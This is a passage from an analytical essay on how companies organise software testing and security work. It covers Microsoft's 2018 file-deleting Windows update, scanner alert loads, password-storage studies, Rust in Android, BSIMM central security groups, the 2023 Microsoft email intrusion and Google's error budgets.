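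Microsoft stopped the release after two days. Only people who had clicked "check for updates" had received it, and the company said 0.01% of installations had led to reports of data loss. It offered free help recovering files but could not guarantee success.

Windows Insiders had reported the fault months before the release. bit-tech's *Windows 10 October 2018 Update fixed, Microsoft claims* noted that Microsoft's October post did not explain why the company had released the update anyway. In the post, Microsoft announced that Insiders could now mark a problem's severity, so that serious faults would stand out even if few people reported them. In November, Microsoft wrote that it was still looking for better ways to detect serious problems that produce few reports and "potentially weak signals".

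Windows Central's *How a major bug in the Windows 10 October 2018 Update slipped* gives a fuller explanation from unnamed sources. For two years, Microsoft had received a few reports a month from people who said an update had deleted their files. The files were safe, but Windows had logged these users into a temporary account with an empty Documents folder, and Microsoft had since added a message to explain this. When Insiders began to actually lose files, they described the same symptoms, and engineers who read their reports mistook the new bug for the old problem.

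The Register's *Memo to Microsoft* (2018) blamed the loss of the testers and called for their return. It argued that Insiders were enthusiasts who differed from Microsoft's business customers, and pointed out that the final version had skipped the last of the three Insider stages. Skipping it was careless, but that stage might only have given engineers more reports to misread.

A good tester might have asked what would happen if one of the "empty" folders had something in it. Gergely says SDETs were good at finding unusual cases like this. A tester might also have tried to reproduce the Insiders' reports instead of matching them to a known bug. But this is speculation, and Microsoft had product recalls in the 1980s and 1990s too.

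### Looking for a fair comparison

The Windows record can't show what effect removing testers had, because Microsoft changed so much else at the same time. It began releasing major updates every six months, recruited the Insiders, moved tests to virtual machines, and combined its work on PCs, phones and the Xbox into one system. Any of these changes could have caused or prevented faults.

A better comparison was possible inside Microsoft for a short time in early 2014, when some web teams had merged their roles and most other teams still had SDETs. Microsoft does not seem to have published one. But the teams that merged first shipped daily and could fix a mistake the next day, so they would probably have done well in any comparison.

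Outside Microsoft, *Quality Experience* (Prechelt, Schmeisky and Zieris, 2016) compared three teams that built parts of business web portals, one with testers and two without. The teams without testers released often, learned quickly from real use, and felt responsible for the results. Handing work to testers seemed to slow that learning more than it improved quality. However, in Khalane's (2013) study of Scrum, a method of working in short cycles, developers without a dedicated tester had too much to do and lacked testing skills.

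Neither study isolates the effect of testers. Prechelt and colleagues studied how successful teams manage without testers, so their work can't show how often teams fail without them. They do say that working without testers requires a modular design, in which engineers can change one part without disturbing another. That condition helps to reconcile the two findings. It also bears on Windows, where two separate changes in the October update combined to delete the folders.

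### Detection after release

For Windows, Microsoft partly replaced inspection before release with detection after release. It let more faults reach some users and relied on finding and fixing them before they reached everyone. This can be sensible under Deming's rule, which compares the cost of inspection with the cost of a defect that gets through. If a website can withdraw a bad change within minutes, a defect that gets through costs little, so inspecting less saves money overall.

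The trade depends on failures being visible, reported, reversible and small at first. These conditions make more specific two premises of the argument from precedent, that an organisation can count failures soon enough to act and that somebody can repair the ones its checks miss.

The October update did start small, which probably saved a lot of files. At a rate of one in 10,000, about 70,000 people would have lost files if the update had gone to all 700 million devices, though people who seek out updates early may be unusually likely to have redirected a folder. If one victim in ten reports the loss, Microsoft would need about 300,000 installations for a 95% chance of receiving at least one report, and about 30 people would have lost files by then. A staged release therefore can't prevent all the damage, and it limits the damage only if somebody takes the first report seriously.

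People who looked in the old folder could see the failure, but Microsoft's diagnostic data may not have shown it. Microsoft collects this data from millions of devices and relies on it, as it explains in *Data, insights and listening to improve the customer experience* (2019). Crashes show up clearly in the data, but an update that deletes a folder as coded may finish without any error, and Microsoft then depends on users' written reports to learn of the problem.

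Users did send reports, which meets the condition as stated, but the condition is too weak because engineers also have to recognise what a report means. The new severity rating may help, although Windows Central expected many Insiders to exaggerate.

The case failed outright on reversibility. Microsoft could withdraw the update, but that did not restore documents for people whose only copy was in the deleted folder. A company can rely on detection for most of its changes and still have someone other than the developer inspect the few it cannot undo. Code that deletes users' folders would be easy to identify as one of those changes.

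## Shift-left security and the load on ordinary developers

Developers elsewhere were taking on security work while Microsoft's developers took over testing. The "shift left" of DevSecOps moved security work earlier in development, and usually onto the people who write the code. A company that practises DevSecOps might scan each code change, check every night for flaws in the outside code it uses, and monitor the running service for attacks.

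Doing security work earlier and giving it to developers are separate changes. At Microsoft, specialist security advisers reviewed a product team's plans at the start of a project. A company could also have developers do all the security testing in the last week. The usual argument for shifting left is that flaws cost many times more to fix later. If true, that is a reason to look for flaws early, but not a reason to choose developers over specialists to do it.

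### The hundredfold cost of late fixes

In a popular version of the argument, an error that costs 1 unit to correct during design costs 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. *Rubric*, a note on the history of these ratios, traces them through the author Roger Pressman to 1981 course notes, which he credited to the IBM Systems Sciences Institute. There is little evidence that the institute existed. The newsletter Computer Things, relying on an exhaustive search by Laurent Bossavit, reports that the institute study cited in many articles does not exist.

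Another chart was meant to show that early mistakes cost more the later they are found. According to *Diseased disciplines*, a misquoted version showed instead that flaws found in use cost more the earlier they were made. The chart's author had admitted in an earlier article that the study did not record repair times accurately and used averages from other studies.

*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) found that nearly every citation for the effect led back to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* or related work. Boehm had real data from large projects at companies such as IBM and Bell Labs, but the data came from the 1970s, when programmers still used punched cards. A later report on NASA projects listed nine "studies" of the effect, but by Menzies and colleagues' count, four were fictitious examples and only Boehm's used actual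 project data.

They then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers on these projects recorded their working time in minutes, along with the stage at which each defect entered the product and the stage at which somebody removed it. The researchers divided the time spent on each removal task, such as a review or a round of tests, by the number of defects it removed. These are some of the median times per defect, in minutes:

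| Source of the mistake | Removed in the first review | Removed in integration testing | Removed in system testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 14 | 13 |

The largest increase in any median repair time, and the only statistically significant one, was threefold, for planning mistakes that developers found during unit testing. The slowest tenth of repairs followed a similar pattern, so the medians did not obscure a few late bugs that took far longer to fix.

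The projects were mostly small, with a median team of six people and a median length of 61 days, and Boehm had found a flatter curve for small projects. All the teams used the Team Software Process, which relies heavily on reviews and coaching. Two of the researchers worked for an organization that promotes it. Repair times also varied so much that a moderate increase could have gone undetected. But the older sources reported increases of 40 to 100 times before delivery, which would have been hard to miss.

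The data end at delivery, so they leave out the period that matters most for security. After release, a company has to get the fix onto its customers' computers, and an attacker may already have used the flaw. If thieves copy a database of passwords, correcting the code that stored them might still take ten minutes, but the thieves will keep the passwords. This is a good reason to find security flaws before release. It is a much weaker reason to find them in the first week rather than the eighth, and Microsoft's compulsory final review could also catch them before release.

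### How the work reaches a developer

In Microsoft's threat-modelling example, a staff directory program lets employees upload photographs. A developer on that program might get a comment on their latest change from a code scanner, which looks for patterns that often mean trouble, and a dependency alert about a flaw in the outside library that opens the pictures. The developer might also have to update the threat model, because the program now accepts photographs by email, and close a ticket from the security group about an old upload page written by a colleague who has since left.

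Each of these requests is reasonable, but together they add to the developer's other work. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) explains that warnings about code already on its way to users usually arrived as tasks, and that one engineer could easily have hundreds waiting. Engineers could miss an important warning among the trivial ones, or spend hours on a problem that turned out not to exist.

A scanner's precision is the share of its alerts that point to real flaws. It can be low even when the scanner is usually right. Suppose a team of eight developers writes code each week with 2,000 places where a certain kind of flaw could occur, and 20 of them contain it. The scanner catches 90% of the flaws and wrongly flags 5% of the clean places:

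- real alerts: 0.90 × 20 = 18
- false alarms: 0.05 × 1,980 = 99
- precision: 18/117, or about 15%

At ten minutes an alert, the team spends 19.5 hours a week reading alerts, about half of one developer's working week, and 16.5 of those hours go on false alarms. Fixing the real problems takes additional time. Each developer gets about 15 alerts a week, and the chance that any given ten in a row are all false is nearly one in five. A developer who has just had such a run will probably start closing alerts after a glance, especially those that resemble the last few.

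The scanner's precision falls further as the code improves. If the team learns to make half as many mistakes, the scanner finds nine real flaws a week but still raises about 99 false alarms, so only 8% of its warnings are correct. Developers who make fewer mistakes therefore have more reason to ignore it.

Developers may therefore remove more flaws with a less sensitive scanner. Suppose the team changes the settings so that the scanner catches 60% of flaws but wrongly flags only 1% of clean places. It now raises 32 alerts a week, 12 of them real, and reading them all takes a little over five hours. If the developers deal properly with every alert, they remove 12 flaws, compared with nine if they dealt properly with half the alerts under the old settings.

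Deming's rule for inspection explains why a company and its developers may disagree about whether to read the alerts. If reading each alert takes ten minutes of a developer's time, at a cost of $15, and 15% of the alerts are real, reading them all saves money whenever a missed flaw costs more than about $100. Most security flaws that attackers find will cost far more than that. But the developer loses the ten minutes today, while the company pays for the missed flaw, perhaps years later. So the fifth premise of the argument from precedent, that the production team gains when failures fall, may be false here.

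### The same warnings at two different times

False alarms can't be the only reason developers ignore warnings. Facebook built a tool called Infer that looks for faults such as crashes without running the code. At first, Infer ran overnight on all of Facebook's Android code. The Infer team read the results, picked 20 to 30 and assigned them to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The team thought fewer than 20% of the warnings were false alarms, but developers acted on almost none of them.

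Facebook then had Infer comment on each new change during code review, when another developer reads the change before it is merged into the main code. Developers fixed more than 70% of the problems it reported, with the same analysis and the same rate of false alarms as before.

The developers told the Infer team that a warning from the overnight list made them stop their work and think about other code, which they might never have worked on. During review, they already had the relevant code in mind, and the warning was usually about something they had just written.

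The comparison was not a controlled experiment. The overnight warnings concerned old code that had already been running, perhaps for years without trouble, and changing it carried some risk. New changes had no such record. Still, a rise from almost nothing to 70% is too large for the age of the code to explain fully. Many security groups take the overnight approach when they send a product team a spreadsheet of findings.

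Facebook gave some of this work to specialists. A second tool looked for security and privacy flaws, and only its most reliable kinds of warning went straight to the person who wrote the code. Less certain warnings went first to a security engineer on duty, who could block the change and help rewrite it. The least certain stayed on a list for specialists.

Google's approach also depends on a dedicated team that updates its tools. Google tracks how well the tools perform, and it counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer does nothing about it, even when the flaw is real. The owners of a tool therefore can't excuse an ignored warning by proving that it was correct.

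### Asking developers to store passwords safely

A scanner at least shows developers where to look, but often they have to notice for themselves that a task involves security. Storing passwords is a good test, because the task is common and the right method is well known. A secure website stores a hash of the password instead of the password itself. A hash is the result of a calculation that is practically impossible to reverse. The website also adds random text, called a salt, so that two people with the same password get different hashes, and it makes the calculation slow so that a thief cannot try billions of guesses.

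Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, gave 20 computer science students a day to write the registration page of a social network. They asked ten to store passwords securely and did not mention security to the other ten, none of whom protected the passwords. Of the ten who were asked, seven used some form of hashing, and four scored at least six points out of seven, which the researchers counted as secure.

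Knowledge made surprisingly little difference. The student with the lowest self-rated security expertise was one of the four, but never got registration to work. Two students tied for the highest rating, and the one nobody had asked for security stored the passwords in plain text.

Many students said they would have done better for a real employer. To test this, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, posed as a start-up and hired 43 freelance developers to write a similar page. They excluded one who suspected it was a study. Of the 21 they asked for security, 13 used some kind of hashing in their first version, compared with 4 of the 21 they did not ask.

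An explicit request therefore made a large difference, and it takes almost no effort. But the researchers counted any hashing as secure here, including old methods that a modern computer can attack quickly. Only five of the 21 freelancers who had been asked, and two of the others, scored six points in their first version.

When a freelancer submitted code that stored passwords in plain text, the researchers asked for secure storage, as a client with little knowledge of security might. One freelancer replied that it was "a piece of cake" and ten minutes later added an outdated hash with no salt. Of the 43 freelancers, 14 ended up using either encryption, which anyone with the key can undo, or Base64, an encoding that anyone can undo without a key. One of the Base64 users thought it "very tough to decrypt". *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) also found that developers who stored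 passwords insecurely believed they were following best practice. Developers like these would report in good faith that they had done the security work.

The freelancers also seem to have wanted more money for security work. At €100, 12 of 18 accepted the job when the description didn't mention security, but only 11 of 31 accepted when it did. At €200, 14 of 20 accepted with security included. One freelancer who had delivered plain text asked for another €20 to fix it. An employee usually can't ask for more money when a manager adds security to the job, and is more likely to take the time from something else.

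### Making the ordinary way the safe way

The main reply is that ordinary developers shouldn't need to know how to store a password. A secure default is a tool, library or platform built so that its ordinary use is safe. Specialists solve the problem once, and other developers get the solution without thinking about it.

The password studies show why the secure option has to be the default. Half of the students worked with Spring, a set of ready-made components that includes a good password function. Across the 2017 study and a second one with 20 more students, all but one of the Spring users who added any security scored six points, while those who had to put the protection together themselves scored from two to six. But none of the Spring users added security successfully unless the researchers had asked for it. Because the function was optional, people who weren't thinking about security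 had no reason to look for it.

Defaults worked at Facebook, where the security tool team started with a list of past serious flaws and found that the programming language or a safer framework now prevented most of them. One framework let developers build web pages immune to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a page to run malicious code in a visitor's browser. Developers using that framework therefore did not have to read warnings about cross-site scripting.

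Google has gone further with Android, its operating system for phones. Many of the worst flaws in such systems are memory-safety flaws, such as the one described earlier, where a C function copies 40 characters into a space meant for 16. Google now writes much of its new Android code in Rust. This language normally checks such operations, and programs that break certain rules about memory can't be built. Developers still have to learn Rust, but they don't have to remember to check each copy.

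Memory-safety flaws in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). Google's *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that in 2025 they made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time. Google had found one potential memory-safety flaw in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, and caught it before release. Google's older C and C++ code had about 1,000 such flaws per million lines. One flaw is too few for a reliable rate, but even if the Rust code contained five more, the rate would be only 1.2 per million.

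Rust also seems to have saved developers time, whereas a scanner takes up their time even when it works well. Changes in Rust spent about 25% less time in code review than changes of similar size in C++, and Google had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Some of this may reflect differences in the work, since a new component in Rust is probably easier to change than an old one in C++. But many developers worked in both languages, which makes it less likely that Google just gave Rust to its best people.

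The one potential flaw was in CrabbyAVIF, which handles image files. Android's memory allocator, another default, would have turned an attack on the flaw into a crash. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where developers can do things the language normally forbids, such as controlling hardware. Google responded to the flaw partly with deeper training on unsafe code. Writing such code still takes specialist knowledge, but fewer developers need it, and reviewers can look for the marked blocks.

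The share of Android's flaws that involve memory safety can fall without the total number of flaws falling. If Google found 50 memory-safety flaws among 250, the share would be 20%, and if it then found 750 more flaws of other kinds, the share would drop to 5% without anything becoming safer. The fall in the number of memory-safety flaws from 223 to under 50 is therefore better evidence than the falling share. The total number of flaws is still large. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) describes one of that month's flaws as critical because an attacker could use it to run code on a phone without any action by its owner. In December Google fixed 85 more, two of which could allow the same kind of attack, according to The Hacker News' *Google Fixes Android Video Decoder and IMS Flaws That Could Allow RCE* (2026).

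AI coding tools strengthen the case for defaults. If the team of eight used AI to write three times as much code with the same density of flaws, its original scanner would raise 351 alerts a week, and each developer would spend more than seven hours a week reading them. Rust's checks would apply to the extra code without anyone reading more alerts. AI could also reduce the load. If an AI tool first filtered out nine-tenths of the false alerts without losing any real flaws, the team could read the remaining 84 in 14 hours, less than it spent before using AI. The result would depend on how many real flaws the tool discarded by mistake, and the developers would be badly placed to notice those mistakes.

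### Spreading the labour or the protection

Shifting left and building secure defaults both fit the slogan that security is part of every team's job, but in different ways. Shifting left gives each developer some security work, whereas a secure default protects the teams that use it while most of the expertise stays with the people who build it.

The password studies support spreading security work to ordinary developers only if someone explicitly asks for it and someone competent checks the result. At Facebook, developers were willing to fix flaws in code they had just written, so that work can move to them, but specialists still had to decide which warnings were worth showing. Android is the best evidence for spreading the protection rather than the work. Menzies and colleagues' results don't favour either approach, but they remove much of the reason for rushing to give developers security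 work in the first weeks of a project.

Defaults work best for mistakes that take the same form in thousands of programs. In the staff directory, a safe language would remove most of the danger from a malformed picture. It would not stop an employee from replacing a colleague's photograph by editing the number in the web address, because the language has no information about whose photograph it is. A well-designed framework could make every page check permissions, but the product team would still have to decide whether a manager's assistant may change the manager's picture, perhaps with a specialist to point out that the decision is needed.

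## What central security groups kept

In most large companies, the specialist who helps a product team with a decision like that belongs to a central software security group. The main survey of these groups is the Building Security In Maturity Model, or BSIMM, which began in 2008. Its assessors interview people at each company and give credit for each activity they find from a list of more than 120 security activities. A company's score is the number of activities credited, so a company that does a lot of security work scores high even if its software has many flaws.

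The latest edition covers 111 organisations with 223,700 developers, according to its publisher, Black Duck (2026). The sample is self-selected, and Black Duck's *BSIMM16 Report* (2026) describes it as "top" initiatives. Black Duck also sells application security, so it benefits if readers decide they need more of it. A company must have a central group before anyone will assess it, so a company that abolished its group would drop out of the survey. BSIMM therefore has data on what central groups do but not on how companies manage without them.

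The groups are small. In Black Duck's *BSIMM14 Report* (2023), which covers 130 companies, the median company had one full-time specialist for every 72 developers. Among companies with at least 700 developers, the median was one for every 145. The averages are much higher because of a few outliers, including one group of 892 people. The ratio seems fairly stable over time. Security Boulevard's *[Infographic] BSIMM10 by the numbers* (2019) gave an average of one specialist for every 73 developers, and the 2023 edition's totals of 3,600 specialists and 270,000 developers work out to one for every 75.

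At that ratio, a specialist cannot check everyone's work. If each of 72 developers makes one change a day and a security review takes ten minutes, the reviews take 12 hours a day. The most common activities in 2023 were therefore mostly ways of organising or automating checks. About 91% of companies had security checkpoints in their development process, 90% linked the security group to incident response, and 86% used automated code review tools.

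### Champions

Many central groups train developers or testers, called "champions", to lead on security within their own teams. In 2023 the 130 companies had about 7,500 champions, twice the number of full-time specialists. Eighty of the companies had champions, and the median number at those companies was 40.

Using a security champion is almost the reverse of embedding a specialist, since the champion has learned some of the specialists' skills but usually still works for the product manager. When a release is late, that manager decides whether the champion spends the week on a threat model or a missing feature.

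Companies with champions scored 25% higher on average. Of the 26 companies with the highest scores, 23 had champions, compared with 10 of the 26 with the lowest. But older security programmes tend to have both higher scores and champions, and Black Duck says it cannot tell which causes which.

The total number of specialists and champions seems to matter too. Weir, Migues and Williams, in *Exploring the Shift in Security Responsibility*, analysed BSIMM assessments of 211 companies over 12 years. The number of activities a central group carried out had a correlation of 0.69 with that total. The paper says this explains 69% of the variation, but the correct figure is the square of the correlation, about 48%. The number of developers per specialist had almost no relationship with the number of activities. That makes some sense, because writing a security standard takes about the same effort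 for 500 developers as for 5,000.

### Five functions and the reasons for keeping them

Developers did more security work, and central groups also did more for developers. Weir and his colleagues had expected "shift left" to reduce the central groups' work as developers took it over. Five functions in particular have good reasons to stay outside product teams.

Incident response needs a view across products. If an attacker breaks into the staff directory through a flaw in its picture decoder, the directory's team can repair its own program but probably doesn't know which other products use the same decoder, or whether the attacker has already moved on to one of them.

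Few people can invent new kinds of attack. A company with 50 product teams may employ only two of them, and no single team could keep them busy. It is also hard to get a product manager to pay for this work. Of the 73 activities that Weir and colleagues assigned to central groups, developing new attack methods was the only one with no direct beneficiary outside the group.

Penetration testing is done separately so that the testers are independent, since the people who built an upload page have already defended it against every attack they could think of. But independent testers don't have to belong to the central group. In 2023, 88% of companies hired outside testers, and Weir and his colleagues assigned only two of the seven penetration-testing activities to the central group. They also suggested that testing skills would become more important among champions than among central specialists.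 I think it would be a mistake to rely on champions for a product's final test, because they would be testing the work of close colleagues for a manager who wants to ship it.

Standards and shared tools have economies of scale. If 50 teams each choose a way to store passwords, somebody has to check 50 choices instead of one approved library. The share of companies with a board to review security standards rose from 27% in 2015–16 to 52% in 2019–20. Black Duck's 2026 edition reports that over 40% more organisations were setting standard collections of technology for developers to build on.

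A manager with a launch on Friday has a conflict of interest when deciding whether a missed security requirement can wait until next month. Many companies seem to have been slow to act on this. In the companies' most recent assessments between 2015 and 2020, 88% had defined security checkpoints, but only 43% enforced them and tracked exceptions. At nearly half of these companies, a team could apparently miss a checkpoint and release its product without anyone having to approve it, though it may be sensible for a new programme to define its checkpoints before enforcing them. In the 2023 edition, eight more companies enforced checkpoints.

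### What the groups gave up

Central groups usually gave up routine review, the headcount for security work inside product teams, and the first look at new designs. The survey only weakly supports the claim about routine review. Between 2015–16 and 2019–20, the share of companies whose central group reviewed code when it had the chance fell by four percentage points, to 53%. Specialists still reviewed some code at most companies, but with one specialist for every 72 developers, they could have seen only a small part of the total.

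Among companies with repeat assessments, many central security groups grew substantially between 2016 and 2018 and then stayed about the same size or shrank slightly. But much of the additional security work went to people on the product teams' payroll, such as the champions, whom a security chief can't reassign when a more serious problem turns up elsewhere.

The most important loss for central security groups may be the chance to review designs early. By 2023, Black Duck was describing engineering teams that installed their own security tools and set up their own cloud systems, often without what an experienced central group had learned. A specialist who first sees such a system at a checkpoint can still find bugs, but persuading the team to redesign it is much harder because other software already depends on the design.

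### Microsoft and the stolen key

Microsoft broke up its Trustworthy Computing group in 2014 but kept most of these central functions, at least formally. The security advisers, however, now reported to managers in a product division.

In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigates major incidents, explains how they did it in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

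When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, an identity system issues a token, a kind of digital pass, and signs it with a secret key. The email service checks the signature and lets the holder in. The hackers had a key Microsoft created in 2016, so they could sign their own tokens.

The old key was so useful because Microsoft had not retired it in March 2021 as planned and had no alert for aging keys. Microsoft changed the keys for consumer accounts by hand, and it stopped changing them altogether in 2021 after a major cloud outage linked to that process. The system for business accounts already changed its keys automatically, but Microsoft had never finished extending this to consumer accounts.

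A consumer key also shouldn't have opened a business account. At customers' request, Microsoft had begun listing both kinds of key in one place, but had not properly updated the software kits that developers used to tell them apart. This flaw let the hackers use the stolen key to get into almost any account on the service, anywhere in the world.

The State Department detected the intrusion through an alert its security staff had written, called "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert used a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium service. Microsoft worked out within about ten days of the department's warning that someone was forging tokens. It then identified the other victims, most of whom nobody else could have found. This supports keeping incident response central, but a central team still needs the right records. Microsoft didn't have the logs to establish how or when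 the hackers had stolen the key they used to forge the tokens, and it still didn't know after nine months and 46 hypotheses.

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It said Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul, and found that the company had given too little priority to security investment and risk management. Other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked. The board also criticised Microsoft for a September 2023 blog post that gave a probable explanation for the theft. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence for a central part of this explanation, but did not correct the post until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

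Of the five central functions, shared standards and the control of exceptions seem to have failed most clearly. Microsoft had a good method for changing keys but used it in only one of two similar systems. The flawed software kits were a shared tool that was insecure by default, so developers who used them in the ordinary way got an unsafe result. The decision to stop changing keys was in effect an exception to a security rule, and it had no expiry date. A central group that tracked exceptions might have asked in 2022 why this one was still open. The board does not describe anyone who asked or whose job it was to ask.

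### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft launched its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, while the board was still investigating, and expanded it in 2024. It appointed deputy chief information security officers for its engineering divisions and tied part of its top executives' pay to progress on security. Cyber Security News' *Microsoft’s Secure Future Initiative* reports that security also became part of every employee's performance review, and by April 2025, 99% of employees had completed the required security training.

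The deputies look like embedding on a large scale. How independent they are depends on who appoints and promotes them. A deputy whose career depends on the head of the cloud division is in much the same position as the security advisers were after 2014, while one who answers mainly to the chief security officer is freer to object to a launch.

In April 2025, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) put the effort at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, and called it the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. A Microsoft press release (2026) put the figure at 35,000 engineers by February 2026 and mentioned more than 50 new ways of detecting attacks on the company's systems. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* had rejected an earlier version of the "largest" claim because Microsoft had not stopped developing its main products,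 as it did in 2002. The new effort is far larger in working time, at 374,000 person-months by April 2025, compared with 17,000 for the Windows halt, which took 8,500 people about two months. But Thurrott has a point about priorities, because Microsoft visibly gave up two months of new features in 2002. The review board had also suggested that Microsoft consider prioritizing security work over new cloud features until it had made substantial security improvements.

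Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says that three objectives had reached their target, three were nearly complete and twelve had made significant progress. THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025) reported 28 objectives in April 2025. If that number hasn't changed, ten were in none of these groups more than two and a half years after SFI's launch. Some objectives may be very difficult, and Microsoft's count doesn't measure how much harder its systems have become to break into.

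### Absorption, authority or a large target

Microsoft's defenders could argue, with some justification, that a company with more than a billion customers will always attract the best hackers, and that one of them will eventually succeed. The hackers in this case had been active for more than 20 years, and Google linked at least one entity tied to them to the group that broke into Google in 2009. A single intrusion is also poor evidence about how well a company organises its security. But being a large target explains only why the hackers kept trying, not why a key due for retirement in 2021 still worked in 2023. Other large cloud providers are targets too, and the board found that they had responded to the earlier attacks by redesigning their identity systems.

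It is also hard to blame the absorption of security work into product teams. If that had been the main problem, we would expect to find an ordinary flaw that a trained specialist would have caught in review. The mix-up between consumer and business keys might have been one. But nobody needed to review code to know that Microsoft had deliberately stopped changing its consumer keys to avoid another outage.

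Weak central authority fits the facts better, since nobody made the consumer system adopt the safer method or put a time limit on the pause. But the board did not report that security specialists had objected and been overruled. They may have had enough formal authority and never used it, or they may have agreed that another outage was the greater risk. Andrew Harris had earlier warned about a different flaw in Microsoft's login systems, and the central response centre rejected his warning before the product team did, so giving that centre more authority would not have helped him.

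Microsoft left most security work with the product teams, put deputy security chiefs alongside them and changed what executives were paid for, which suggests that it thought the problem was authority and incentives. It may have had little choice about leaving the work with those teams, because no central group could have taken back work that needed the equivalent of 34,000 engineers.

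## Error budgets as a lever for specialists

A security adviser at Microsoft who refused to approve a release might have to defend the refusal to executives each time. Google's site reliability engineers, the specialists who keep its services running, agree with each product team in advance how much the service may fail. Once it has failed that much, releases stop, and the engineers don't have to judge any individual release.

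### The fight over releases

Developers get credit for launching features, and the people who run a service get the blame when it breaks. These jobs conflict because most breakdowns, roughly 70% by Google's estimate, follow a change. Ben Treynor Sloss, who founded Google's reliability group, joked on a company podcast that he could make Google super reliable by shutting down the system that manages code changes.

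At many companies, the staff who run the software respond by adding launch reviews, which may grow to include a check for every past cause of an outage. Developers then avoid reviews by relabeling launches, for example as "incremental updates", or by splitting up the product so that fewer features need one. Neither side can easily prove the other wrong, since the developers know how carefully they tested a feature and the operations staff know how well the service is running. Google's *Embracing Risk* says the usual compromise may only reflect who negotiates better.

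### Objectives, budgets and burn rates

A service level indicator is a measure of how well a service is working, such as the share of requests that succeed. A service level objective is the target for that measure over some period, such as 99.9% over 30 days. The error budget is one minus the objective, in this case 0.1%.

Over 30 days, the budget allows 43.2 minutes of complete outage, or 1,000 failed requests if the service receives a million. Product managers choose the objective, and an automatic monitoring system measures the service's actual reliability. The managers set the objective below 100% because users can't tell 99.999% from 100% when their own phones and home networks fail far more often. Google also treats the objective as a maximum, since a service that greatly exceeds it could have launched more features.

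The burn rate is the current error rate divided by the error rate the objective allows. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts the full 30 days. If the objective allows 0.1% of requests to fail and 0.15% are failing, the burn rate is 1.5 and the budget will run out after 20 days. In a complete outage, the burn rate is 1,000 and the budget lasts 43 minutes.

Google's *Alerting on SLOs* recommends paging an engineer when a service uses 2% of its 30-day budget in one hour. Since 30 days is 720 hours, that is a burn rate of 0.02 × 720 = 14.4. A service with a 99.9% objective reaches this rate when 1.44% of its requests fail, and its budget would then last about two more days. A burn rate of 1.5 would never trigger this alert, so Google also suggests opening a ticket when a service uses 10% of its budget in three days.

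### When the budget runs out

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives a model policy for an online game. If the game has exceeded its error budget over the previous four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases, except security fixes and repairs to the most urgent bugs, until the game is back within its reliability objective. If the team's own bug or mistake caused the overrun, the team must also work on reliability. If a company-wide network failure caused it, the team may continue developing features. Any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a written investigation and at least one top-priority repair.

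The policy exempts security fixes and urgent bug fixes from the freeze, so nobody has to approve them. It doesn't name anyone who can grant other exceptions, but the chief technology officer settles disagreements about the error budget calculation or what the policy requires, and could presumably allow a release that way. Some versions of the system give senior developers a few "silver bullets", each of which allows one release during a freeze and expires if unused.

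*Applying the Escalation Policy* (Tipton and Bramley, 2018) describes a gentler policy, modelled on one that a Google team used. The reliability engineers block releases only if the 30-day budget is gone and nobody has found the cause. In one scenario, a service with a 99.9% objective begins failing 0.15% of requests for no obvious reason. The reliability engineers ask the developers for help after a week and stop releases on day 20. On day 60, with the 90-day budget gone too, they ask executives for more engineers.

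The two policies can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a faulty update to another team's system makes half of all requests fail for an hour, in a service that normally uses half its error budget on background errors. The outage is equivalent to 30 minutes of complete failure, and the background errors add about 20 more over four weeks. The total exceeds the four-week budget of 40 minutes, so releases stop under Thurgood's policy. Under Tipton and Bramley's, releases continue if the reliability engineers know the cause and think it unlikely to recur. Their policy seems more sensible, but it brings back some of the judgement that the budget was supposed to remove. Google Cloud (2018) called a freeze a last resort, and Treynor Sloss says freezes are very rare.

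### Why a number can be stronger than a veto

Google generally has fewer than one reliability engineer for every ten developers, according to its *SRE Engagement Model*. A group that small can't judge every launch, and it usually knows less about a new feature than the people who wrote it. Treynor Sloss told Murphy in *In Conversation* that his engineers therefore "measure and enforce" but don't assess the developers' work.

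Suppose a photo service is allowed 1,000 failures this month and has already had 400. The albums team wants to skip a week of testing and launch on Monday, while the search team plans to launch two weeks later. If a bug in albums causes 700 more failures, the service will exceed its limit and the launch freeze will delay the search team. The search team therefore has a reason to ask for more testing, and it probably understands the albums code better than the reliability engineers do. Treynor Sloss hadn't anticipated that developers would police each other like this, but came to think it very important.

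With a budget, the reliability engineers only have to show afterwards that the service failed 1,100 times, whereas a veto would require them to show on Friday that the albums feature was risky. The product managers also accepted the limit before anyone knew whose launch it would delay, which makes it awkward for them to call it unreasonable now. The resulting freeze is a promise that managers have to keep, though Treynor Sloss calls it "a physics problem".

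At Google, a few disputes reached a vice-president and eventually the chief executive, who always backed the reliability engineers, "so people don't even bother trying anymore". Treynor Sloss acknowledged that other companies might not provide that support.

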